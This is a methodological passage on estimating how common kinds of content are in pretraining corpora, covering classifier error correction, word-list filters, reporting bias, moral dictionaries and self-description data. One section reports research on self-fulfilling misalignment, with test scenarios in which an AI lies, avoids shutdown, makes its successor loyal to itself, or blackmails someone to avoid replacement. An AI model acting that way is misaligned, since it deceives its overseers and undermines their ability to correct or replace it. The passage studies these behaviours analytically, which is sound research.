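Researchers can correct a count for both kinds of error if they know how often each occurs. Let θ be the true prevalence. Sensitivity, r, is another name for recall, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of documents without the content that the classifier flags anyway. Specificity is 1 − f. Then

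flagged share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

The first term comes from correct flags and the second from false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues use:

**θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)**

Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of a corpus and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The result then depends almost entirely on the specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 documents without the content | Corrected prevalence |
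| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.997 | 30 | 0.25% |
| 0.996 | 40 | 0.13% |
| 0.995 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.994 | 60 | −0.13% |

At a specificity of 0.996, for example, the calculation is (0.005 − 0.004) / (0.80 − 0.004) = 0.0013, or 0.13%. At a specificity of 0.995, false alarms would account for every flag. The negative prevalence in the last row is impossible, so it would be a sign that the specificity was wrong for this corpus or that chance had affected the count. Raising the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 only lowers the 0.13% to 0.11%.

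It is hard to tell a specificity of 0.996 from one of 0.995. If readers confirmed that 10,000 documents were free of the content and the classifier flagged 40 of them, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 28 to 52 per 10,000. The corrected prevalence could then be 0.28% or zero.

For rare content, reading a sample of the flagged documents, as Mattheis did, is usually better because it doesn't require knowing the specificity to the third decimal place. The number of missed documents would still be unknown.

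### Error rates from another corpus

The correction also requires error rates that apply to the corpus being studied. Ceron and colleagues classified 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Two language models labelled 3.84% of the documents left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning, with one model's answer used when they differed. There were 1.77 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 1.82).

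When Ceron and colleagues tested this method on American news articles that people had labelled, it gave 14% of the neutral articles a political leaning. At that rate, it would have labelled at least 13% of Dolma 3 as political, more than twice the actual 6%. The rate for general web text must therefore be much lower, presumably because most web pages have little to do with politics. The exact rate matters, because at 3% about half of the political labels would be wrong. Their other test used 145 Dolma documents, all left- or right-leaning, so it doesn't measure how often the method mislabels neutral pages.

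The method also missed a larger share of left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. On the documents from Dolma, its recall was 0.81 for the left and 0.89 for the right, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the left. Correcting for this difference alone would raise the ratio from 1.77 to 1.94, which is outside the confidence interval. The interval is narrow because it accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes.

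The finding that left-leaning text is more common has better support than the exact ratio. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets by web address alone, and found an imbalance in the same direction. They also report that the balance of support and opposition in the training data on eight policy issues correlated with the models' answers at 0.88 on average, but they don't claim that the data caused the answers.

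### Classifiers that respond to words

A classifier can make the same mistakes as a word list. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wanted to add moral comments to harmful documents in Dolma 3 before training. To find these documents, they used a classifier called SafeLM, which scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe harm). They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore some of the flagged documents.

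Of 975 documents that SafeLM had rated severe, Claude rated only about 26 (2.7%) severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms included lists of piracy keywords, records of who owns a web address, and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely and are likely to contain words such as "toxic", "fatal" and "explosive". SafeLM apparently responded to words like these rather than to the document's purpose.

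SafeLM rated 1.0% of the documents as severe. If Claude's judgements are right, the truly severe ones among them make up only about 0.03% of the corpus. Minder and colleagues chose a low threshold to avoid missing harmful documents, and false alarms hardly mattered to them because each one only meant adding a comment to a harmless page. But the same ratings would be useless for measuring how much severe material the corpus contains.

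The audit used labels from a model instead of from people. It covered only documents that scored 3 or higher, and more than 95% of the corpus scored lower. If one in 2,000 of the lower-scoring documents was severe, those severe documents would outnumber the confirmed cases.

### Estimating the share of AI-generated pages

Researchers studying AI-written text have dealt with these errors more fully. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that a language model had written or revised text on about 24% of web pages in August 2026. Their 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes uncertainty about the detectors as well as the sample.

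The researchers took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that also supplied the text of C4. The snapshots were made between January 2019 and August 2026. Random sampling would have produced too few pages from the small number of websites that many others link to, so the researchers divided sites into six groups by their position in the web's network of links and sampled each group separately. They then weighted the results by how many pages from each group the crawl contained. The estimated share of pages with AI text was 11.6% in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central.

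The older snapshots gave them a way to measure false alarms. Language models had written hardly any web pages before 2022, so nearly every page from those years that a detector flagged was a mistake. In an invented example, a detector flags 2% of pages in 2021 and 22% in 2026, and tests on texts of known origin give it a sensitivity of 0.85. The corrected share for 2026 is

(0.22 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 0.24

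Visokay and colleagues did this more elaborately, using one detector for all pages and a second for pages in English. Their statistical model estimated separate false positive rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of website, and allowed for changes after 2022. Greater uncertainty about an error rate widened the final interval.

Common content is also easier to measure. A false positive rate of 0.5% would ruin an estimate of extremist writing, but makes little difference when a quarter of all pages contain the content being measured. Sensitivity matters more for common content. If a detector flagged 20% of pages with no false positives, the true share would be 25% at a sensitivity of 0.80 and 22% at 0.90. The sensitivity estimates came from benchmark texts, which may not represent the newer models people now use or the ways they edit the output. If the detectors miss more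 of today's AI text than the statistical model allows for, the true share could be above the interval.

No period of the web is known to be free of extremist writing, so researchers cannot use a date cutoff like 2022 to measure false alarms. They would need a large set of ordinary pages known to contain no extremism, and people would have to read tens of thousands of pages to put one together.

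## Depictions of AI in a pretraining corpus

Language models train on much of what people have written about how AI systems behave, including novels, news reports and research papers. A model trained on many accounts of AIs deceiving people might behave deceptively when a developer tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behavior here means acting against what developers and users want, for example by lying to them or avoiding shutdown.

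The researchers trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus with the usual amount of writing about AI, and another of the same size on a copy they had filtered with a word list to leave as little of that writing as possible. When asked what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation, the model trained on the full corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the filtered corpus chose it 31% of the time.

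The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses better text. Tice and colleagues don't present 9.30% as the share of the corpus that is about AI, and there are several reasons not to read it that way.

### How the filter works

The list has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a document |
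| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | alone |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | alone |
| AI laboratories | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | alone |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | with a term from one of the four rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates | with an intelligent entity |
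| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | with an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | with an intelligent entity |
| Existential risk terms | 33 | extinction | with an intelligent entity |

Any of the 221 terms in the first four rows is enough to flag a document. The other terms flag a document only when one of 128 entities appears with one of 336 negative terms, which makes 43,008 possible pairs. The two terms can be anywhere in the document, and the program ignores capitalization.

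The program doesn't check whether the negative word has anything to do with the entity. "Our robot vacuum has met all its cleaning goals" would match, because "goals" is one of the negative nouns. A biography of the artist Ai Weiwei that mentions a dangerous journey would probably match too.

### What the 9.30% measures

Most of the flagged documents matched on a pair of terms, and the next most common match was a general AI term. Technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" dominated the 20 most frequent triggers. A tutorial on training a neural network to read handwriting is about AI, but it doesn't depict an AI doing anything to anyone. "Transformers" can also mean electrical equipment or a line of toys.

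Another frequent trigger was "agents" appearing with "risk", which would also match a page about insurance agents. The flagged documents were mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and the military and government. Some of the biology pages may discuss AI, but biologists also write about extinction and disease-causing agents.

Tice and colleagues accepted such errors on purpose, putting recall ahead of precision because they wanted to remove nearly all the writing about AI. They regard the list as unsuitable for training a commercial model. The choice was sensible for the experiment, but they give no figure for precision, and without one the share flagged is a poor measure of prevalence. The true share is hits × precision / recall, which would be 5.2% if precision were 50% and recall 90%, but 1.6% if precision were 10% and recall 60%.

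The 9.30% also appears to be a share of tokens, since 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens remained after filtering. The share of documents is probably lower, about 3.5% if the ratio was the same as for C4's blocklist, which flagged 21% of tokens and 8% of documents. For midtraining, the researchers report that 46.6 billion of 50 billion tokens remained, which is a loss of 6.8% instead of 7.88%. The 7.88% may be a share of documents, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

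The size of the figure also reflects a limit of 10% of the training data, which the researchers set while building the list. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project to keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data, used a blocklist that also removed about 10%. Dangerous biology and AI are unlikely to be equally common on the web. More plausibly, the figures are similar because people who build blocklists keep adding terms until they are about to lose more text than they can spare.

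### Longer documents match more often

Suppose that a document has a 20% chance of containing a listed negative word in any 1,000 words, whatever its subject. If the chance is the same throughout, a document of n words will contain at least one with probability

1 − 0.8^(n/1,000)

That is 11% for a 500-word page and 89% for a 10,000-word transcript (roughly an hour of conversation), even though the transcript is no more negative than the page.

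The difference is larger when a search requires both kinds of word. In this table, a document also has a 5% chance per 1,000 words of mentioning an intelligent entity in passing, and the two kinds of word occur independently.

| Length in words | Negative word | Entity | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 11% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 36% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 40% | 36% |
| 80,000 (a novel) | nearly 100% | 98% | 98% |

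The transcript is 20 times as long as the page but more than 100 times as likely to match. Words in real documents cluster by subject, so the actual figures would differ, but a list like this will flag nearly every long book that mentions a robot once. So comparing the share of novels flagged with the share of forum posts flagged would mostly measure the difference in their lengths.

One way to limit the effect is to look only at the text near a search term. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a 2026 study of how people talk about AI in newspapers and on Twitter, keeps only the parts of a newspaper article within two sentences of a term, an average of 84 words. When the researchers used whole articles instead, the results were similar, but fewer of the topics they found were specific to AI.

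A rule of this kind would prevent a match between "robot" in one chapter and "dangerous staircase" in another. A long document would still have more chances to match than a short one, so researchers should count passages or tokens as well as documents. The rule would also miss stories that spread the relevant words across chapters. For example, a novel may call a character a robot in the first chapter and only "he" in the twelfth, where he commits a murder.

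### A podcast about other humans

Tice and colleagues print three documents that their list flagged. One, from the midtraining data, contains part of a podcast transcript, with the end of an advertising break and a single remark by the host, followed by a quiz question about the advertised course. The host says that if there were "another intelligent human-like species" as clever as people, the two would be in "genocidal conflict" until one side lost. The researchers' caption describes this as a conflict between humans and AIs. In a separate analysis, the language model GPT-5.1 also picked the document for removal.

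In the full transcript from The Jordan Harbinger Show, the remark is about human evolution. Before the break, the guest, Byron Reese, had asked why only one species on Earth had developed technology and cities. Eleven seconds after the host's remark, Reese answers that "there used to be other sapiens and there aren't anymore". The host does mention AI about 13 minutes before the remark, when he says that many people fear losing their humanity to it.

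The excerpt stops just before the reply that would have shown what it was about. It doesn't mention AI, robots or machines, so a reader who has only the excerpt has to guess, and someone looking for texts about AI will naturally guess AI. A better word list wouldn't prevent this mistake, nor would a better model given only the same few lines.

Whether the document is a false hit depends on how the category is defined. The researchers' category includes any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with people, which might cover another human-like species. But the document would not belong in an inventory of how texts depict AI.

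The other two printed documents are about AI, but neither shows an AI acting against anyone. One reports a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, with a picture caption about a robot that looks for land mines. The other is a column warning that AI is "dangerous snake oil" when people apply it to the wrong problems. The printed documents are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate precision, but they do show how varied the writing counted in the 9.30% is.

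### Documents chosen with the same words

Tice and colleagues developed the list using 529 documents that they had labelled themselves. Of these, 230 depicted misaligned AI or other intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans. The rest were neutral about AI, unrelated to it or, in a few cases, positive. They wanted the list to catch all 230 while staying under the 10% limit.

This leaves no independent estimate of recall. Whenever a draft of the list missed one of the 230 documents, the researchers could add a term from that document, until the list caught them all. To measure the list's recall on other texts, someone would have to test it on documents that weren't used to write it.

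The choice of documents made the task even easier. The researchers took them mainly from pages in the corpus that contain science-fiction terms, a collection of AI safety literature, and LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length. Pages found by searching for a term such as "Skynet" necessarily contain it, and writers on AI safety use a shared technical vocabulary in nearly everything they write on the subject. The audit of the economic policy uncertainty index had a similar weakness.

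If the list had matched all 230 documents in a random sample of such writing, its recall would almost certainly be above 98%. But depictions of this kind are probably rare, so collecting that sample would mean reading a great many documents.

### Created servants that the list would miss

Stories about created servants that turn on their makers are much older than the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Some well-known ones use few of the words on the list.

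| Story | What happens | What the text calls the servant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *R.U.R.* | Manufactured workers revolt and kill almost all humans. | robot |
| *Frankenstein* (Mary Shelley, 1818) | A being made in a laboratory murders its maker's brother, friend and bride. | creature, fiend, daemon |
| "The Bell-Tower" (Herman Melville, 1855) | A mechanical bell-ringer strikes its inventor dead. | names and descriptions of a mechanical figure |
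| The golem of Prague (legend) | In some versions, a rabbi's clay servant runs wild. | golem |
| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (Goethe, 1797) | A broom under a spell fetches water and will not stop. | broom |

Of the example entities that Tice and colleagues print, only "robot" would find any of these. The full list of 128 may well include "golem" or "automaton". But nobody would think to add "broom", and adding "creature" would be impractical because, together with "dangerous", it would flag a large part of all writing about animals.

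A modern story can avoid the vocabulary just as easily. Here is an invented one:

*Mrs Alder built Tom out of a boiler, a gramophone and the best pair of legs she could afford. For nine years he carried up the coal. In the tenth he locked the cellar door with her behind it, and sat down in her chair.*

No reader would doubt what has happened. The passage calls Tom nothing but "he", and its only violent act is turning a key.

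The length effect complicates the test. A complete copy of *Frankenstein* is long enough to contain a matching pair by accident, such as "agents" in one chapter and "consciousness" in another. A schoolchild's one-page summary is much less likely to match. The program could therefore count the novel only because of its length and miss the summary, even though both tell the same story.

It is hard to say how much the filter missed, but if even 0.1% of the 453.5 billion remaining tokens came from stories like these, that would be about 450 million tokens. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues changed a model's answers by adding about 500 million tokens of stories and articles about AI during midtraining. They wrote that text to match their test questions, so ordinary fiction would presumably have less effect per token.

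Depictions of golems may also have no effect on how a model behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it removed everything on the list at once. Until someone tests this, a researcher who wants to count only the depictions that affect a model's behavior has no firm rule for deciding which ones to include.

### Whether the amount matters

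Each question behind the 45% and 31% figures describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. Tice and colleagues also trained two models on the full corpus plus documents that language models had written for the purpose. These documents, about 1% of the training data, showed AIs taking either the misaligned or the aligned action in situations like those in the article questions.

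| Training data | Misaligned answers: article questions | Misaligned answers: textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered corpus | 31% | 22% |
| Full corpus and misaligned stories | 51% | 40% |
| Full corpus and aligned stories | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on the full corpus was close to chance on the article questions. The filtered model chose the aligned action noticeably more often on both sets of questions. This is fair evidence that something in the flagged text affected the answers.

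The result is much weaker evidence about which part of the filtered text made the difference. The filter removed stories about murderous machines, but also machine learning tutorials, news about AI companies and any pages about insurance agents it caught. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model may not have known about the considerations that make a misaligned action attractive, rather than lacking bad examples to follow. They could afford only one training run for each version of the data, so the effect of chance differences between runs is also unknown. Separate runs that removed only the technical text or only the stories would help to tell these explanations apart.

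Adding documents produced evidence against a simple link between the number of bad examples and bad behavior. Stories about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers by six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the textbook questions. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on those extra stories gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Adding stories about aligned AIs reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering did, and filtering the corpus as well added little. A developer who wants a better-behaved model may therefore get most of the benefit by adding such stories, without knowing how many negative depictions the corpus contains.

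OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a follow-up with a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training on problems in mathematics, coding and question answering, and none received safety training.

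On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on aligned and on misaligned documents behaved about equally well, and neither did worse than the model trained on no extra documents. The two exceptions were a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, where the model trained on aligned documents did better, and a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, where the model trained on misaligned documents did better. When the models acted as agents, for example by writing code, their average scores did not differ significantly.

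These results make it less likely that a few hundred million tokens of stories will change how a deployed model behaves. OpenAI added the documents late in training and never removed the ordinary writing about AI that its model had already been trained on, so the results don't refute the filtering result. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that intervening earlier might work better. It is still unknown whether the amount of writing about AI in a corpus matters for a large model with full training.

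### Counting exact phrases about AI

A word search works better when the question is about wording. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated where chatbots learn to say that they have no feelings by counting the stock phrases for this in four collections of text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens in three of them. The Pile predates the spread of chatbot transcripts on the web, while Dolma includes some.

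| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues for fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 |

"As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and it is about 9,500 times as common in the fine-tuning dialogues as in Dolma. Because the phrase has a fixed wording, lexical search can measure its frequency well. These counts are good evidence that models learn the phrase after pretraining, from examples that developers chose.

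The same method is less informative about depictions. Šekrst also counted phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", and found 1,415 in Dolma and 138 in the Pile. This shows that both corpora contain depictions of talking machines. But 1,415 is tiny for a corpus of trillions of tokens, and most fictional machines have names, so a search for "the AI responded" misses lines that a novelist attributes to HAL or to Mrs Alder's Tom.

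Even a search for "I don't have feelings" can match both a chatbot's statement about machines and a web page containing "I don't have feelings for him anymore".

### Readers' judgements of AI in the news

To count attitudes to AI, researchers can collect passages with a word search and then have people read them. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016 and selected every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000. Three paid readers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed from a set list, such as better healthcare or humans losing control.

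Judging paragraphs instead of whole articles kept the length effect small at this stage. It also gave readers enough text to connect a word like "its" with the AI it referred to. The relevance rating removed false hits, so "robot" could stay in the search without inflating the results.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. The filter's 43,008 negative pairs might give a different impression, but they come from web pages, not newspapers. The share of AI articles expressing concern about losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. Readers marked this concern only 231 times in 30 years, fewer than eight times a year on average, so the early figures must be based on very few articles.

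The total also depends on how many readers have to agree. To choose that number, Fast and Horvitz checked every paragraph that at least one reader had marked for another concern, military uses of AI.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall among marked paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The researchers counted a paragraph if at least one of the three readers marked it, because many of the concerns were rare. They reported a recall of 1.00 only because they didn't check paragraphs that all three readers had left unmarked, and they acknowledge that true recall would be lower. If readers voted on loss of control as they did on military uses, about 187 of the 231 paragraphs counted really expressed the concern. Requiring two votes would have reduced the count from 231 to about 110, and requiring three would have reduced it to about 34.

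A single label assigned by readers can also cover articles with different attitudes. One concern on the list was that AI was making too little progress. In later years, many of the articles with this label discussed earlier disappointments and mentioned the concern without necessarily endorsing it.

To check the trend, Fast and Horvitz trained a simple classifier on the readers' labels for loss of control and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where the concern also rose. The classifier's precision was 0.8 on a sample of 100 posts, but they do not report its recall. Like the newspaper study, the check included only texts containing "artificial intelligence". If writers in the 1980s more often wrote "expert systems" or "thinking machines", the newspaper search would have missed more of the early coverage, and part of the later rise in writing about AI could come from a change of name.

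*Method, Mind, and Morality* uses a broader search. Its terms include "artificial agent", "autonomous vehicle", "big data" and "bot", and a statistical model then groups the resulting passages by topic. A longer list reduces the problem of changing names, but it also returns more irrelevant passages, such as those about spam bots. For a pretraining corpus, researchers could use a similarly broad search and have a language model read each passage, with enough of the surrounding text to tell early humans from machines. They would also need a random sample of the documents that contain none of the search terms, because the search would miss relevant passages such as those about Tom and the broom.

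## Norms and personas in training text

A story about a murderous robot has to contain the robot, whatever the author calls it. A norm, meaning a shared expectation about how one ought to behave, can go unmentioned in a text even if everyone in it obeys the norm. People seldom write that they waited their turn or left a stranger's lunch alone. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

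| Phrase | Occurrences |
| --- | --- |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| inhaled | 984,613 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| exhaled | 168,985 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". "Inhaled" is nearly six times as common as "exhaled", although people do both equally often. That may be partly because inhaling smoke or medicine is worth mentioning. The same bias affects mentions of accidents. American motorcycles had about 101,000 crashes in 2006 and planes had 83, but phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common as "motorcycle crash" and "motorcycle accident".

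Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so they leave out what listeners already know. People also prefer to write about what interests them, and unusual things aren't always interesting. A scratch on somebody's left arm is less common than brown hair but much less likely to be mentioned. The bias also varies by genre. Gordon and Van Durme don't claim to have measured how widespread it is, because that would require knowing how often these things really happen.

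### Breaches, excuses and blame

Suppose people in a town always line up for the bus. Nobody writes about the thousands of mornings when they do. Then a man walks past everyone and gets on, and one passenger writes, "He just sailed past us." The man apologizes online, "I honestly thought you were all waiting for the 14." Someone replies, "Were you raised in a barn?" These three sentences are good evidence of the norm, but none of them states it or contains a word such as "line", "turn" or "fair".

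Rules appear outright in laws, etiquette guides and signs, but people mostly write them down for children, newcomers and those who ignore them. For example, a sign against feeding the ducks suggests that people have been feeding them.

The number of complaints therefore depends on how often people break a norm and on how much others mind:

reports = occasions × share with a breach × share of breaches that someone writes about

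In these four invented towns, people board a bus a million times a year:

| Town | Boardings where someone pushes in | Share of those that someone writes about | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 1% | 1,000 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| D | 60% | 0% | 0 |

Town D has no reports because nobody there thinks lining up matters. Town B has few because nearly everyone lines up. Towns A and C have the same count, although pushing in is ten times as common in A. A researcher with only the reports couldn't rank the towns by how strong the norm is.

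Some strong norms come up often in writing. Few are stronger than the norm against murder, yet the word "murdered" is common because a single murder can produce hundreds of articles. The norms least likely to appear are probably those that hardly anyone would think of breaking, such as not sitting on a stranger's lap on the bus.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for constructions that reveal what a writer takes for granted. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "She left without even saying goodbye" implies that she should have said it. A search for "without even" would find some sentences like this, along with irrelevant ones such as "without even noticing". It would help a researcher discover norms, but the number of hits would still depend on how often people broke them. Such inferences can also be weak. From "Molly handed me a blue pencil", one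 of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, a reader can conclude only that pencils aren't always blue.

### Moral words in Google Books

Another approach is to count moral words. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 terms in Google Books from 1900 to 2007. The terms came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list for a theory that divides morality into five domains. Six researchers compiled the list by writing down synonyms, antonyms and associations for each domain, then removing words whose main meaning isn't moral, such as "just". Four raters then checked passages containing some of the words.

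| Set of terms | Subject | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General morality | Good and bad, right and wrong | Fell until about 1980, then rose sharply |
| Harm | Suffering and care | Fell gently until about 1960, with rises around both World Wars, and rose steeply from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Equality, rights, cheating | Fairly flat, then fell from the late 1970s |
| Ingroup | Loyalty and betrayal | Rose steadily |
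| Authority | Obedience, hierarchy, tradition | Peaked in the late 1960s |
| Purity | Sanctity and contagion | Fell until about 1980, then rose |

Wheeler and colleagues gave each term a score of 100 in its peak year, scaled its other years in proportion, and averaged the scores in each set. A rare word therefore counts as much as a common one. If one word doubles from 1 to 2 uses per million and another falls from 1,000 to 800, their average score rises from 75 to 90, although their total use falls by about a fifth.

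Wheeler and colleagues conclude that English-language books lost moral content for most of the twentieth century and regained it after 1980. They tentatively connect the recovery with the social conservatism of the Reagan and Thatcher years, but advise great care with such explanations. *Changing morals*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, reports less carefully that people have attached more importance to caring for others and keeping them safe since the 1980s.

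That is a claim about what people value, and the counts can't establish it. Words about suffering also became more common around both World Wars, when there was more suffering to write about.

The Authority set is an even clearer example of a misleading score. Its peak in the late 1960s was especially marked among "vice" terms, which name violations of the norm and include forms of "defy", "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel". Wheeler and colleagues looked at these terms separately and interpret the rise as a crisis of authority, which is much more plausible than the respect for authority that a high overall score might suggest. Even the separate counts don't show whether writers condemned or supported the rebels.

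The average for a set of terms is also meaningful only if the terms rise and fall together. When the researchers randomly split the Fairness set in half, the two halves moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.82, so they warn against relying on that set's trend. The other five sets scored at least 0.90 for consistency. But a change in the mix of books could also make words rise and fall together, so high consistency doesn't prove that a set measures a moral attitude. The General morality and Purity series have a correlation of 0.98 over the years, which could mean that two parts of morality changed together or that something else moved both.

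Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that Google's collection came to include more scientific writing during the century. They argue that some moral terms became more common even though neutral scientific prose should have made them rarer. This reasoning is less convincing for "group", a positive term in the Ingroup set, because scientists often write about control groups and age groups. "Value", one of the General morality terms, has the same problem.

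### Moral dictionaries and human readers

Later dictionaries rely more on readers. According to *MoVa* (2025), more than 500 people marked moral content in about 1,000 news articles to produce the Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. It gives each of its 3,270 words a probability of belonging to each moral domain. A program adds up these probabilities for every listed word in a text, as *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) explains. Only 88 words appear in all three of the best-known moral dictionaries, so researchers who choose different dictionaries largely count different words.

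Dictionary scores match human judgements of moral content poorly. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) describes dictionary methods as popular but very inaccurate, and *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that they have poor precision compared with trained language models. The comparison in the Mformer study used Twitter posts, news and Reddit posts. Dictionaries might do better or worse on books from 1910, but readers from that time can no longer label the text to test this.

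The human judgements depend on how researchers handle disagreement between readers. Researchers usually record a moral value if at least one reader sees it. *Beyond Human Judgment* criticizes a study that required a majority, because this left mainly the clearer cases. "Nice way to talk to your mother" could express a norm about kindness or one about respect for parents, and three readers might well disagree about which. If researchers drop such sentences, any method will look more accurate than it would on ordinary text.

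Even when a word expresses a moral value, it can stand for different norms. Kraft and Klemmensen (2023), in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that liberal and conservative politicians use the same moral terms but attach different meanings to them. A count of "fair" would combine a politician who calls a tax cut fair because people keep what they earn with one who calls a tax rise fair because the rich can afford it.

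A newer approach by Ramezani et al. (2026) automatically reconstructs how moral views of a concept changed over time. It should be better than counting a fixed list of moral words for studying how people judged slavery or smoking. However, it only works on concepts that have their own word, and some norms, such as not sitting on strangers' laps, have no everyday word.

### What people call themselves

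A persona is a consistent character, with traits and a manner of speaking, that a text presents or a model adopts. People often describe their own characters on personal websites, which makes self-descriptions a natural place to start. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected them as follows:

1. They searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl, made between 2020 and 2023, for English pages whose web address contained "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio".
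2. They separated individuals from organizations. Where the address didn't settle it, a classifier used clues such as pronouns and personal names.
3. On individuals' pages, a language model picked out the social roles that people claimed, such as "designer" or "mother".
4. They paired each page with another page chosen at random from the same website.

The dataset covers 10.3 million websites, of which 2.6 million belong to individuals. The model found at least one role on 77.7% of the individuals' pages, and those pages had an average of 5.5 roles per page.

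Lucy and colleagues decided against simple string matching because a word such as "customer" on an About page often refers to somebody else. They labelled 1,000 sentences by hand, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.836, which suggests that people can agree on whether somebody says "I am a designer". The model trained on those labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.898 on held-out sentences.

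The roles don't represent everyone who writes on the web. Creative and media occupations were the most common group, on about 1.1 million websites, but a wedding photographer, for example, needs an About page more than a nurse does. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that reporting bias also affects their data, since the analysis leaves out people who don't describe themselves. They didn't try to identify race or gender, partly because people state them less often.

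The roles also don't describe behavior. Suppose a plumber's About page reads, "I'm a patient, friendly plumber and a proud dad", but he insults his customers on his blog. The method should record "plumber" and "dad". It would not record his claim to be patient, because patience isn't a role, or the insults. Lucy and colleagues did compare roles with the vocabulary of the randomly chosen pages, but that kind of comparison would mostly show what topics people in each role write about, such as pipes for plumbers.

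Developers also filter web pages before training. Lucy and colleagues reproduced a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites. An inventory of the web would therefore overstate how much text by home inspectors is seen by a model trained on the filtered pages.

### Characters spread over many passages

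A role can fit in one phrase, but a trait such as patience usually takes several passages to recognize. Suppose patient people are angry in 10% of their forum posts and irritable people in 50%, and that there are equal numbers of each. After one angry post, the chance that its writer is irritable is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

If three of the writer's five posts are angry, the chance is about 97%. A reader needs to know that the same person wrote all five.

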